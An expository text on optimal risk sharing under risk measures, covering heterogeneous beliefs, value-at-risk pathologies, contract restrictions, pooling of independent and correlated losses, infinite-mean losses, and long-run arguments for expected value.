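Acciaio and Svindland consider two agents who trade only on a finite list of events, such as an interest rate rise or a flood. Both agents give every event on the list positive probability, and the first agent's probabilities are rational numbers. Suppose the second agent has a finite penalty for the first agent's probability measure P₁. Then an optimal division exists for every total if either bets alone bring no gain or P₁ attains the supremum in the second agent's dual representation for some loss.

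If the second agent is coherent, the further condition holds whenever P₁ is in that agent's dual set. The brewer's 0.4 lies in the miller's range only when p is at least 1/3, so the theorem does not cover p = 0.25, although an optimum exists there.

*Risk Sharing under Heterogeneous Beliefs without Convexity* (Liebrich, 2022) covers this case and allows any finite number of agents. Its contracts may depend on every detail of the state. The risk measures need only be consistent, meaning that each respects second-order stochastic dominance under its agent's probability. The agents must agree on which events have probability zero and on conditional probabilities within each cell of some finite partition. The brewer and the miller satisfy the last condition, with wet and dry summers as the cells.

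The remaining condition must hold for every agent except possibly one. It requires a measure to which all agents give a finite penalty, and under which any non-zero position that the agent in question would accept at every scale has a strictly positive expected gain. At p = 0.25, the measure that changes only the probability of a wet summer, to 0.5, meets this requirement for both agents. The condition allows one risk-neutral agent, or several who share the same beliefs.

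Liebrich's illustration has a slip. It uses levels 1/5 and 1/6 and an event to which the agents give probabilities 1/2 and 1/4. Their ranges, 0.375 to 0.625 and 0.1 to 0.3, do not overlap, so these agents would bet without limit. The example was meant to show that an optimum can exist even if neither agent's dual set contains the other's probability, as it does for the brewer and the miller at p = 0.25.

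Under Liebrich's conditions, there is an optimal division in which each agent's part rises with the total within each cell of the partition. The parts can jump between cells, as the brewer's does when the summer is dry. Cash payments may also have to differ between cells, so the agents cannot settle them separately after dividing the risk.

The minimum can go unattained even when both agents consider every relevant event possible. In an example that Liebrich takes from Acciaio and Svindland, one agent uses half the expected loss plus half the entropic measure with γ = 1, and gives an event B the probability 1/2. The other is risk neutral and gives it 1/4. Suppose the second agent promises to pay the first t if B occurs. For a total loss of zero, the two measured risks then add up to

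½ · log(½ + ½ · exp(−t)).

This falls towards ½ · log ½, about −0.347, as t grows, but never reaches it.

Acciaio and Svindland point out that coarser contracts can solve the problem. If every event on which the agents may trade overlaps both B and its complement, the agents can no longer isolate B, and an optimum exists. Limiting what people can bet on may thus be useful even if it reduces their measured gain.

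### Agents who use value at risk

All agents now use the same P again, but their risk measures need not be subadditive. Two agents who both use VaR_0.9 have to share L, which is positive with probability 0.20. They divide the event of a positive loss into two halves of probability 0.10, and each takes all of L on one half and nothing on the other. Each then pays nothing with probability 0.90, so their values at risk are both zero and sum to zero, even though the expected loss is 17.5 and the largest possible payment is still 200.

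The two agents cannot reduce the sum of their VaR_0.9 values below zero. Each agent's part of L exceeds its VaR_0.9 with probability at most 0.10, so L exceeds the sum of the two values with probability at most 0.20. That sum is therefore at least VaR_0.8(L), which is zero.

*Quantile-based Risk Sharing* (Embrechts, Liu and Wang, 2017) extends this to agents who ignore the worst share αᵢ of outcomes and average the loss over the next-worst share βᵢ. Value at risk at level p has α = 1 − p and β = 0, while expected shortfall at level p has α = 0 and β = 1 − p. The combined measure has the same form, with α = α₁ + … + αₙ and β equal to the largest βᵢ.

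When these two shares add up to less than 1 and the total loss is never negative, the loss can be divided optimally by ranking the states from the largest total loss to the smallest. One agent takes the whole loss on the worst states, up to a probability of α₁, the next takes it on the following states, up to a probability of α₂, and so on. The agent with the largest βᵢ takes whatever remains.

Suppose one agent uses VaR_0.9 and another uses ES_0.8. The first takes all of L in the worst tenth of outcomes, and its measured risk is zero because VaR_0.9 doesn't count losses in that tenth. The second is left with a loss of 50 with probability 0.10, which has an expected shortfall of 25, so the total measured risk is 25. If one agent bore all of L, the measured risk would be 50 for the first and 87.5 for the second.

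For some groups of agents, total measured risk has no minimum. An agent who uses VaR_0.9 can promise to pay any amount t on an event of probability 0.10 without increasing their measured risk. A risk-neutral partner values the promise at 0.1t, so the total falls without limit as t grows. Jouini and colleagues conclude that the sharing problem has "silly results" if one agent uses value at risk. That is right for this pair but too strong in general, because the agent with ES_0.8 limits the gain to a finite amount.

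Ten agents who all use VaR_0.9 do not need such a partner, because they can divide the states into ten events of probability 0.10, one for each agent. Each agent pays 9t if their event occurs and receives t otherwise. The payments add up to zero in every state, but each agent has a value at risk of −t. Common beliefs therefore rule out unlimited bets only if the risk measures also penalize spread to some extent.

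A firm can exploit the same weakness by dividing itself into subsidiaries. Blier-Wong and Lauzier cite Stefan Weber's result that a firm can use this method to reduce its capital requirement almost to zero under Solvency II, the European insurance rules based on value at risk.

### Why the parts no longer rise together

Replacing the agents' parts with less spread-out ones that rise with the total never harms agents with law-invariant convex measures, but it can harm agents who use value at risk. If we average the two VaR_0.9 agents' parts over all states with the same total, each bears half of L and has a value at risk of 25 instead of zero. These agents prefer to concentrate their losses on a few states.

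Every comonotone division of L between these two has a total of 50, because value at risk is additive for comonotone losses. Embrechts and colleagues show that, in general, a comonotone optimum exists only if at most one agent uses a risk measure other than expected shortfall. This condition is not sufficient. The pair with VaR_0.9 and ES_0.8 meets it, but their best comonotone division of L has a total of 50, twice the minimum.

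Optimal parts tend instead to exclude each other, so that one agent pays when the others do not. Wang and Wei (2020) find this for the whole family of measures that ignore one share of outcomes and average over the next. *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) shows that when three or more agents use value at risk, no comonotone division is Pareto optimal under some conditions on the total. Agents who like spread also prefer to gamble against each other. According to *Optimal allocations with distortion risk measures and mixed risk attitudes*, a group that mixes such agents with risk-averse ones behaves like two representative agents, one of each type.

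Divisions of this kind depend heavily on exact probabilities. Suppose L is positive with probability 0.202 instead of 0.20, so that each of the two agents pays with probability 0.101. Both values at risk then jump from zero to 50, and their total is twice what a comonotone division would give. Embrechts and colleagues prove that, in general, an optimal division robust to small errors in the distribution exists if and only if no agent uses value at risk.

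The choice between two definitions of a quantile also matters. If the loss is zero with probability exactly 0.90, every amount from zero up to the smallest positive loss is a 0.9-quantile. The argument above uses the smallest quantile. Liebrich cites a result for the largest: a continuously distributed total has no optimal division between an agent with value at risk and one with expected shortfall if their tail shares add up to less than 1. This is because the first agent's event must then have a probability strictly below the limit, and any such probability can be moved a little closer to it.

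Different beliefs add to these difficulties. Embrechts, Liu and colleagues (2018) show that no competitive equilibrium exists when agents have different beliefs and either all use value at risk or some use it and the others use expected shortfall. That is, no prices lead them to choose parts that add up to the total. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) allows agents to compute quantiles from set functions that, unlike probabilities, need not be additive. The combined measure is again a quantile of this type, or minus infinity.

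### Which restrictions on contracts are harmless

Real contracts have limits, deductibles and capital rules. Blier-Wong and Lauzier ask when it is still enough to consider comonotone divisions, for agents whose risk measures respect convex order. Their sufficient condition, called solidity, is that if a division is allowed, so is every division of the same total in which no agent's part is more spread out in convex order. Replacing the parts with comonotone ones in the usual way then always gives an allowed division, so the result for unrestricted contracts extends directly.

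Many common restrictions meet this condition:

- fixed lower and upper limits on an agent's part
- limits in either direction on the expected value of a part
- an upper limit on the variance of a part, or on its measured risk under any measure that respects convex order
- the requirement that nobody end up worse off than without the contract.

Any combination of them also qualifies. For example, if the part of agent A from the previous section must lie between 0 and 100, the total of 63.75 found there for A and B is the minimum even among contracts that depend on more than the total loss. A limit can change the formula for the parts without changing this pattern. Agents who use the mean plus a multiple of the variance share each additional unit of loss in fixed proportions until one of them reaches a limit, after which the others divide the excess in proportion to their risk tolerances.

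A lower limit on measured risk is not solid, because a less spread-out part may fall below it. A rule that depends on who suffered the original damage is not solid either. If every firm has to keep a deductible on its own losses, the payments for a total of 1 depend on which firm was hit. Limits that depend on the total can also let one agent's part fall as the total grows, for example when a government backstop lets the other agent's part rise by 1.5 when the total rises by 1.

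The most important case of failure is an upper limit on value at risk, because regulators have used such limits widely. In an example of Blier-Wong and Lauzier, two agents share a total that is 4 with probability 0.0025, 2 with probability 0.005 and otherwise 0. One agent uses ES_0.99 and the other uses ES_0.9925. Neither agent's part may be negative, and the VaR_0.995 of each part must be at most 1.

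Without the limit on value at risk, the first agent would take the whole loss, for a total measured risk of 2. Under the limit, that agent's part can exceed 1 with probability at most 0.005, while losses have probability 0.0075. To minimize the total measured risk, the agents split the event on which the total loss is 2 into two equally likely pieces. Each agent pays 1 on one piece, and the first agent pays the full loss on the other piece and when the total loss is 4. The measured risks are 7/4 and 1/3, which add up to 25/12, about 2.08.

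A comonotone division must treat both pieces alike, so the first agent can pay at most 1 whenever the total is 2. The second agent then pays 1 there and, since neither agent's part may fall as the total rises, at least 1 when the total is 4. The best comonotone total is 9/4. Both agents have risk measures that respect convex order, so the limit alone causes the difference. The limit also encourages the first agent to accept very large losses on rare events, because losses beyond the quantile do not affect it.

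Replacing value at risk with expected shortfall restores the comonotone result, since a less spread-out part never has a higher expected shortfall. But a regulator cannot keep the old limit of 1. The total loss has an ES_0.995 of 3, so by subadditivity no division gives both agents an ES_0.995 of 1 or less. If the limit is 1.5 for each agent, the best allowed division is for the first to pay 1.5 whenever a loss occurs and the second to pay the rest. The total measured risk rises from 2.08 to about 2.29 because the new limit depends on the size of extreme losses.

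### Whether the combined measure is still law-invariant

The earlier proof that agents with law-invariant convex measures have a law-invariant combined measure relies on optimal parts that are functions of the total. The proof fails when the parts depend on anything else.

When agents have different beliefs, the combined measure is usually not law-invariant under any agent's probability. Liebrich shows that a weaker property still holds. Two totals have the same combined risk if they have the same distribution within every cell of the partition on which the agents agree. For the brewer and the miller, this means the same distribution in wet summers and the same distribution in dry ones.

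When agents share the same P but their risk measures are not convex, the lowest total risk they can reach by sharing a loss may depend on more than the loss's distribution. *Is the Inf-convolution of Law-invariant Preferences Law-invariant?* (Liu, Wang and Wei, 2020) gives an example with three states of probability 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and two agents who each measure risk by the larger of VaR_{2/3} and zero. If the total loss is 1 in the two less likely states and 0 in the third, each agent can take the loss in one of those two states, and both have a measured risk of zero. If the total loss is 1 only in the third state, its distribution is the same, but the agents can no longer take the loss in different states, and their measured risks add up to at least 1.

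An atomless space removes this obstacle, since one can divide the third state in two. But Liu and colleagues find a subtler one. Let the states be the numbers from 0 to 1 with the uniform distribution. The first agent assigns risk 0 to any loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and risk 1 to every other loss. The second assigns risk 0 to any loss uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and risk 1 to every other loss.

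If the total is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and there is a fair coin toss independent of it, the first agent can take the toss and the second the remainder, which is uniform between −1 and 1. The combined risk is then 0. If the total is still uniform but equals the state itself, it determines the state, so no coin toss is independent of it. Liu and colleagues show that the remainder cannot have the required distribution without such a toss, so the combined risk is 1.

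These two functionals are neither monotone nor continuous, so few people would use them. Liu and colleagues also construct monotone versions that are continuous for increasing sequences of losses, but the combined measure is still not law-invariant. However, they prove that for bounded losses on an atomless space, the combined measure is law-invariant if every agent's measure is law-invariant and at least one is also monotone and translation-invariant.

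Rounding shows why one such agent is enough. Suppose we round the total down to a multiple of a small number ε and let this agent absorb the difference. The agent's measured risk changes by at most ε, and so does the combined risk. The rounded total takes only finitely many values, and the agents can divide the event on which it takes each value as finely as they like. So if two rounded totals have the same distribution, the agents can copy any division of one to the other, and each agent's part keeps the same distribution. The combined risks of two totals with the same distribution therefore differ by at most 2ε for every ε > 0, so they are equal.

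Value at risk is monotone and translation-invariant, so the agents who made the risk of L disappear still have a law-invariant combined measure, VaR_0.8. The law invariance of a group's combined measure is therefore no evidence that the measure is always at least the expected loss.

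## Pooling many separate losses

Agents with the same coherent risk measure can gain a great deal by pooling separate losses, although they gain nothing by splitting one common loss. Suppose a hundred firms use ES_0.95, their losses are independent and each has the distribution of L, and each firm pays a hundredth of the total. Each firm's measured risk then falls from 200 to about 27, while its expected loss stays at 17.5.

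Let X₁, …, Xₙ be losses with the distribution of X, and let Sₙ be their sum. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity give ρ(Sₙ/n) ≤ ρ(X), however the losses depend on each other, so pooling never harms a law-invariant coherent agent. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) recalls the stronger fact that an equal share of the pool is below a single loss in convex order if the losses have a finite mean and their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The lower bound gives ρ(Sₙ/n) ≥ E[X], so pooling can at most remove the excess of ρ(X) over the mean.

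### How fast the excess falls

Suppose the losses are independent with standard deviation σ, and let Sₙ* = (Sₙ − nE[X])/(σ√n) be the standardised sum. For a coherent ρ,

ρ(Sₙ/n) = E[X] + (σ/√n) · ρ(Sₙ*).

By the central limit theorem, the distribution of Sₙ* approaches that of a standard normal variable Z. If ρ(Sₙ*) also approaches ρ(Z), the excess per member is about ρ(Z) · σ/√n. The expected shortfall ES_p(Z) is the standard normal density at the p-quantile divided by 1 − p, which is 2.06 at p = 0.95. The excess is then about 2.06σ/√n, or 0.206σ for a hundred members, and halving it takes four times as many members.

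Föllmer and Knispel (2011), in *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios*, prove this for expected shortfall at every level below 1 and for coherent measures with a set ℳ of weightings. They assume that E[exp(a|X|)] is finite for every a and that the average of log(1/(1 − p)) under a weighting m has a common upper bound for all m in ℳ. The second condition limits the weight near the worst case. The Wang transform satisfies it, and its excess is about λσ/√n, where λ is its market price of risk.

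*Asymptotic Analysis of Risk Premia Under Linear Risk Sharing* (Knispel, Laeven and Svindland, 2026) allows independent losses with different distributions. Each member pays their own expected loss plus a fixed fraction of the pool's deviation from its mean. The losses must have finite variance and obey the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem, and no member's fraction may shrink too slowly as the pool grows. The densities in the agents' dual set must also have a common upper bound, which allows weaker conditions on the tails but excludes the worst-case risk measure.

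Their agents can also have a concave utility function, but its curvature does not affect the leading term. By strictness, ρ(Z) is zero only when the coherent part of the preferences is the expected value, so in every other case the excess falls like 1/√n. For agents who maximise expected utility, the excess falls faster, like 1/n, if their losses are bounded and their utility is smooth. For the entropic measure, it is about γσ²/(2n). Knispel and colleagues connect the two rates to Uzi Segal and Avia Spivak's distinction between first-order and second-order risk aversion. When a risk shrinks to a fraction t of its size, the agent's premium shrinks like t if the risk aversion is first-order and like t² if it is second-order.

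The table gives the measured risk per loss when the losses are independent copies of L. The ES_0.95 figures for the larger pools use the normal approximation, which is slightly too low at n = 100 because L is skewed.

| Number of losses | ES_0.95 | Entropic, γ = 0.01, equal shares | Entropic, γ = 0.01, one insurer holds all | Half expected value, half worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 34.84 | 34.84 | 108.75 |
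| 100 | 26.9 | 17.60 | 34.84 | 108.75 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 17.50 | 34.84 | 108.75 |

The two entropic columns differ because an insurer with n contracts measures ρ(Sₙ), while a member of a pool measures ρ(Sₙ/n). For a coherent measure, ρ(Sₙ)/n equals ρ(Sₙ/n). The entropic measure is additive for independent losses, so the insurer's risk per contract does not fall as n grows. Föllmer and Knispel make it fall by considering only densities Y with E[Y log Y] ≤ c, which gives an excess per contract of about σ√(2c/n).

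### Weight on the worst case

The last column of the table does not change. The probability that a hundred independent copies of L all equal 200 is about 10⁻¹³⁰, but the worst case of their average is still 200. If a weighting puts weight w on the worst case, the excess per head is at least w · (b − E[X]) in a pool of any size, where b is the largest possible loss. Law invariance and coherence alone therefore do not make large pools risk neutral.

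For bounded, independent losses, whether ρ(Sₙ/n) converges to E[X] depends on whether ρ has the Lebesgue property. If ρ has it, convergence follows because the averages Sₙ/n stay within a common bound and converge to E[X]. If ρ lacks it, there is an ε > 0 such that, for every level p below 1, some weighting in ℳ puts at least ε of its weight above p. The excess of ρ(Sₙ/n) over E[X] then never falls below ε · (b − E[X]), even if no single weighting puts any weight on the worst case itself. The stronger logarithmic condition of Föllmer and Knispel guarantees convergence at the rate 1/√n.

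### Common shocks

Independence matters more than the size of the pool. If every pair of losses has correlation c, the variance of Sₙ/n is

σ² · (c + (1 − c)/n),

which never falls below cσ². With c = 0.01, the standard deviation of each member's share stays above 0.1σ. If the common part of the losses is roughly normal, the excess under ES_0.95 is 0.291σ for a hundred members and tends to 0.206σ as the pool grows. An unlimited number of slightly correlated losses is therefore no safer than a hundred independent ones. For L, the measured risk per head tends to 26.9.

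In general, suppose the losses are independent once some common factor F, such as the weather, is known. The average loss then converges to E[X | F], the expected loss given the factor. For a bounded loss and a coherent measure with the Lebesgue property, the risk per head tends to ρ(E[X | F]). By strictness, this limit is above E[X] for every law-invariant coherent measure except the expected value, unless the expected loss is the same whatever the factor.

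The correlation alone does not determine the limit. Suppose one year in twenty is bad for everyone, and the difference between bad and ordinary years again produces a correlation of 0.01 between copies of L. The expected loss is about 37.3 in a bad year and 16.5 otherwise. The limit under ES_0.95 is 37.3, so the excess is twice as large as with a normal common factor. Weak dependence that fades between distant members is less harmful. Föllmer and Knispel note that their proofs still hold if the central limit theorem applies and the exponential moments of the standardised sums are controlled.

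Uncertainty about the distribution of the losses also acts like a common shock. Föllmer and Knispel measure the risk under each of several models and take the largest value, where the losses are independent and identically distributed under each model. The risk per head then tends to the largest expected loss among the models. If a second model gives the amounts 0, 50 and 200 the probabilities 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the limit is 27.5. Different events have probability zero under the two models, because the long-run average is certain to be 17.5 under one and 27.5 under the other. Föllmer and Knispel assume that the same events have probability zero under all models, but their proof does not use this assumption, so the result still covers the example.

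### Losses with infinite mean

Some models of catastrophes, nuclear accidents and operational losses have such heavy tails that the expected loss is infinite. The standard case is the Pareto distribution, where a loss X exceeds x with probability x^(−α) for x ≥ 1. Its mean is infinite if α is at most 1. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that any weighted average of two or more independent losses of this kind is more likely than a single one to exceed any given level x > 1.

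The case of two losses with α = 1 is, apart from a constant, Tasche's earlier example against value at risk, and a short calculation shows why sharing does harm there. Neither loss is ever below 1, so each member's half of the total is at least x whenever either loss is at least 2x − 1. This alone has probability

1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)²,

which is larger than 1/x for every x > 1. Sharing halves the size of each loss but makes large payments more frequent, and here the second effect is stronger. The probability that a member pays more than 10 rises from 0.100 to 0.115, and VaR_0.9 rises from 10 to about 11.4.

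The result also covers heavier tails, some forms of negative dependence, and catastrophes that occur with a small probability. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) traces special cases to 2002 and describes extensions to losses with different distributions. In the market of *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), agents choose how much of each loss to bear at given prices, and changing their total exposure may be costly. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), agents with such infinite-mean losses do not share them at equilibrium, whereas agents who use expected shortfall and have finite-mean losses share them proportionally.

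This cannot happen when the losses have a finite mean. The average of identically distributed losses has the same mean as a single loss, so if it dominated a single loss, the two would have the same distribution. A strictly convex function such as √(1 + x²) would then have the same expected value for both, which is possible only if all the losses are equal. Chen and colleagues prove the same result using expected shortfall.

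The lower bound makes law-invariant coherent measures infinite both before and after pooling, so the penalty does not change their value. Chen and colleagues point out a similar limitation for risk-averse expected utility, which is minus infinity in both cases. The penalty applies to agents who use value at risk or another increasing criterion that is finite for such losses.

Real losses are bounded, at least by the value of everything that could be destroyed. A bound makes the mean finite but may help very little in practice. If the Pareto losses with α = 1 are capped at one million, their mean is 14.8. Pooling two of them lowers ES_0.9 per member from about 125 to 120, as subadditivity requires, but still raises VaR_0.9 per member from 10 to 11.4. The pool needs more than four million members to bring the excess under ES_0.95 down to a tenth of the mean, compared with about three thousand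 for L.

### Many gambles and expected value

Some philosophers use the law of large numbers to argue that a risk-averse agent should maximise expected value. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, illustrates this with a choice between two donations. Option A cures one person of blindness for certain. Option B has a 1/100 chance of curing 101 people and otherwise cures nobody, so its expected number of cures is 1.01. A risk-averse donor may prefer A. But if the donor faces the same choice very often, always choosing B almost certainly cures more people than always choosing A. Under a rule called resolute choice, an agent should make each decision according to the best plan for the whole sequence, so the donor should choose B every time. Johanna Thoma and others conclude that theories which permit risk aversion offer no real alternative to expected value.

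For an agent with a coherent risk measure, this is the pooling result with the signs reversed. By positive homogeneity, the value of the whole sequence divided by the number of gambles equals the value of the average outcome. The argument therefore requires gambles with finite means and enough independence, and a risk measure that puts no persistent weight on the worst outcome. The sequence must also be long enough for the risk premium per gamble, about ρ(Z) · σ/√n, to fall below the difference in expected value.

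Under the risk function r(p) = p², ρ(Z) is 1/√π, about 0.564, and the standard deviation of B is 10.05. The premium falls below 0.01 only after about 320,000 repetitions. One decision a day for eighty years is fewer than 30,000 decisions. Wilkinson mistakenly puts the number of repetitions needed at 11, but eleven repetitions of B have a risk-weighted value of about 1.1, compared with 11 for A. If B cured 150 people instead of 101, about 280 repetitions would be enough. An expected utility agent with u(v) = √v needs far fewer repetitions of the original choice, because its premium per gamble falls like 1/n. Wilkinson correctly reports that this agent needs about 2,540.

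The classic objection comes from Paul Samuelson. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he recalls a colleague who refused to bet on a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100 but offered to accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse one bet at every wealth level the sequence could reach must also refuse the sequence. Such an agent would rather skip the last toss whatever the earlier ones bring, so the same is true of the toss before it, and so on back to the first.

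The theorem does not hold for an agent with the risk function p² and linear utility, who values one toss at −25, two at −12.5 and three at about +9.4. After two tosses, this agent would refuse the third at any level of wealth. They can therefore accept the sequence only by committing to it in advance, as Samuelson's colleague would have had to do. The backward reasoning assumes time consistency, which this agent lacks. The long-run argument requires resolute choice, which means keeping to the original plan even when the agent would later prefer to refuse the third toss.

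Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Anyone with smooth expected utility will accept a favourable bet if the stake is small enough, but reducing the stake doesn't change a coherent agent's decision, because the measured risk shrinks only in proportion to the stake. Someone who considers only the worst outcome will refuse any number of these bets, as Samuelson also observed.

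Exponential utility satisfies the theorem's condition on wealth, because the agent's attitude to a bet is the same at every level of wealth. In *Adding Risks*, Ross (1999) shows that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) replies that risk aversion which declines with wealth is not enough to produce this behaviour. An agent with utility −1/W, where W is wealth, needs wealth of about 400 to accept one toss of Samuelson's bet and 1,103 to accept eleven.

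Wilkinson claims in a theorem that expected utility eventually agrees with expected value whenever absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with total value. The utility function u(v) = v − exp(−v/100) is a counterexample. Its absolute risk aversion falls with v, but an agent who starts at v = 0 accepts up to 19 of Samuelson's tosses and rejects any longer sequence. Long losing runs become rarer as the number of tosses grows, but their disutility grows faster than their probability falls. The theorem needs a limit on how quickly utility falls as losses grow.

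Wilkinson's corresponding result for Buchak's theory requires a continuous risk function. The result is sound for linear utility and bounded outcomes, because continuity rules out extra weight on the worst case. Wilkinson still concludes that risk aversion can affect choices, because the argument doesn't cover several kinds of decision. If two options have the same expected value, the risk-averse agent always prefers the certain one, because the premium shrinks but never reaches zero. For any finite number of decisions, some agents are too risk-averse for their choices to match expected value.

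A decision that an agent makes only once can still benefit from pooling with other risks. If those risks are independent and their combined standard deviation τ is much larger than the new gamble's standard deviation σ, the gamble adds a premium of only about ρ(Z) · σ²/(2τ). But the p² agent would choose B once only if its background risks included about eight million gambles that each pay 2 or nothing with equal probability. A single decision with very high stakes, such as whether to start a war, may matter far more than everything else in the agent's life. Wilkinson stresses that the choice of theory matters most for these decisions.

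If the agent rejects resolute choice, the background must come from risks that the agent will actually take later. Someone who expects to decline all of Samuelson's later tosses gets no background from them. Little background remains near the end of life, and Wilkinson notes that risk-averse theories then differ from expected value more often.

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, finds many more repetitions in the choices of similar agents. Under evidential decision theory, an agent's choice is evidence about what these agents will choose, and all their results count morally. The agent should then compare n copies of each option, where n may be enormous. This removes the problem of short lives but makes dependence between outcomes more important, and Wilkinson raises the possibility that the outcomes of the different choices are correlated. If their common part is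 roughly normal, a correlation of about 0.000003 between the outcomes of B is enough for the p² agent to prefer A, however many copies there are.
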